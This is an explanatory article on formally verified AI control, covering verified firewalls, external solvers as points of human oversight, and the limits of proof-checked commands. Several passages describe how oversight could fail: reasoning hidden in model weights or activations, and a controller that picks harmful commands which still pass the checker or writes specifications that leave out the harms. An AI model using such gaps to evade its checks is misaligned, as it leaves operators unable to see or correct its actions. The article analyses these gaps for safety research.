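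HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, is a good precedent for this work. Its formally verified software ran on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and withstood sustained attacks by testers. The proofs covered the software and not the helicopter's flight, but that was enough to make the helicopter harder to hack.

ARIA attributes the change of direction to rapid AI progress and the greater urgency of cybersecurity, not to any failure to model physical systems. Even so, the programme has moved towards problems where Dickson's objection matters less, because a firewall processes data that engineers can describe exactly. The purpose of the proofs has also changed from limiting what a particular AI can do, as a gatekeeper does, to protecting infrastructure from any attacker, human or AI, with a verified firewall.

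### What people can see and limit

External solvers may make AI safer by giving people a place to observe and limit a system. When a model calls a solver, its request passes through software that people control. They can log the request, refuse it, limit the running time or remove the solver. If the network does the same computation in its weights, they lose that point of control.

Suppose the grid controller uses an external planner to find sequences of switch operations. If it sent the planner a request for a way to cut power to a hospital, the operator could see the request before the controller issued any command. If the search happened inside the controller's neural network, the operator might see only the first command, which could look harmless.

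Tegmark and Omohundro want to move computation out of neural networks for a related reason. They argue that networks are good at discovering algorithms, but that ordinary code can often run those algorithms just as efficiently, and people can verify the code. In a small example from *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an automated method turned a network's algorithm for addition into Python code, and researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

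*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that a system that ran only verified code would lose any skill that no one could turn into such code. For example, a physicist can usually write a program for a rocket-steering method they have discovered, but not for the way they recognise their mother.

The visibility argument is getting weaker as models depend less on solvers. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more planning problems than the best planner without tools, and GPT-6 Astra can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. Such models can still solve problems when their solver is removed, and a log of solver calls omits the reasoning they do themselves.

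The steps of a compiled interpreter inside the model may still be visible. Percepta's design writes them out as text, which an operator could log, but a design that kept them in its activations would leave no such record.

People can still block the resulting action whether the search runs in an external solver or in the model's weights. The command to switch off line 2 has to leave the neural network before it can affect the grid, and a checker can examine it at that point. Moving a search into the weights therefore makes the search harder to see or restrict, but doesn't make the resulting command harder to check.

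Solvers also make models more capable of both useful and harmful tasks. The external planner that made GPT-5.4 so much better at logistics problems would help just as much with a harmful delivery. A solver that can prove a power grid will survive any single equipment failure can also find the failures it wouldn't survive, which is useful to attackers as well as engineers. Giving a model a solver may add more risk than oversight if no one logs or limits the calls.

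### A correct output and a safe system

A proof that a command meets the specification doesn't show what the AI is trying to achieve. Suppose 1,000 different commands would pass the grid's checker in any given hour, and one of them would cause a harm that the specification omits. A controller that chose among them at random would cause that harm about nine times a year, while one whose goal was to cause it could do so every hour, with a valid proof each time.

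Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a proof is equally valid whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it. If the specification covered every harm and the world model were accurate, the controller's aims wouldn't matter, because no harmful command could pass the check. But the more harms the specification omits, the more safety depends on the controller's aims.

Commands that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Each of two controllers might prove that it can safely switch off one line, assuming all the other lines stay on. If both commands take effect in the same minute, both assumptions are false. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, which would prevent this mistake, but only if the people who write the model know that the other controller exists.

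The proof also has to be about the system that is running, and Ammann notes that a regulator or customer who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is. If a controller was updated after the proof was made, the proof may no longer apply, even if every step is correct.

Ammann expects AI agents to do much of the work of writing models, specifications and proofs, but acknowledges that the value of their help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. If the AI that proposes commands also drafts the specification, it could deliberately omit harms that its commands would cause. People therefore have to examine the specification themselves. ARIA is funding tools to help them by highlighting unusual cases and hidden assumptions.
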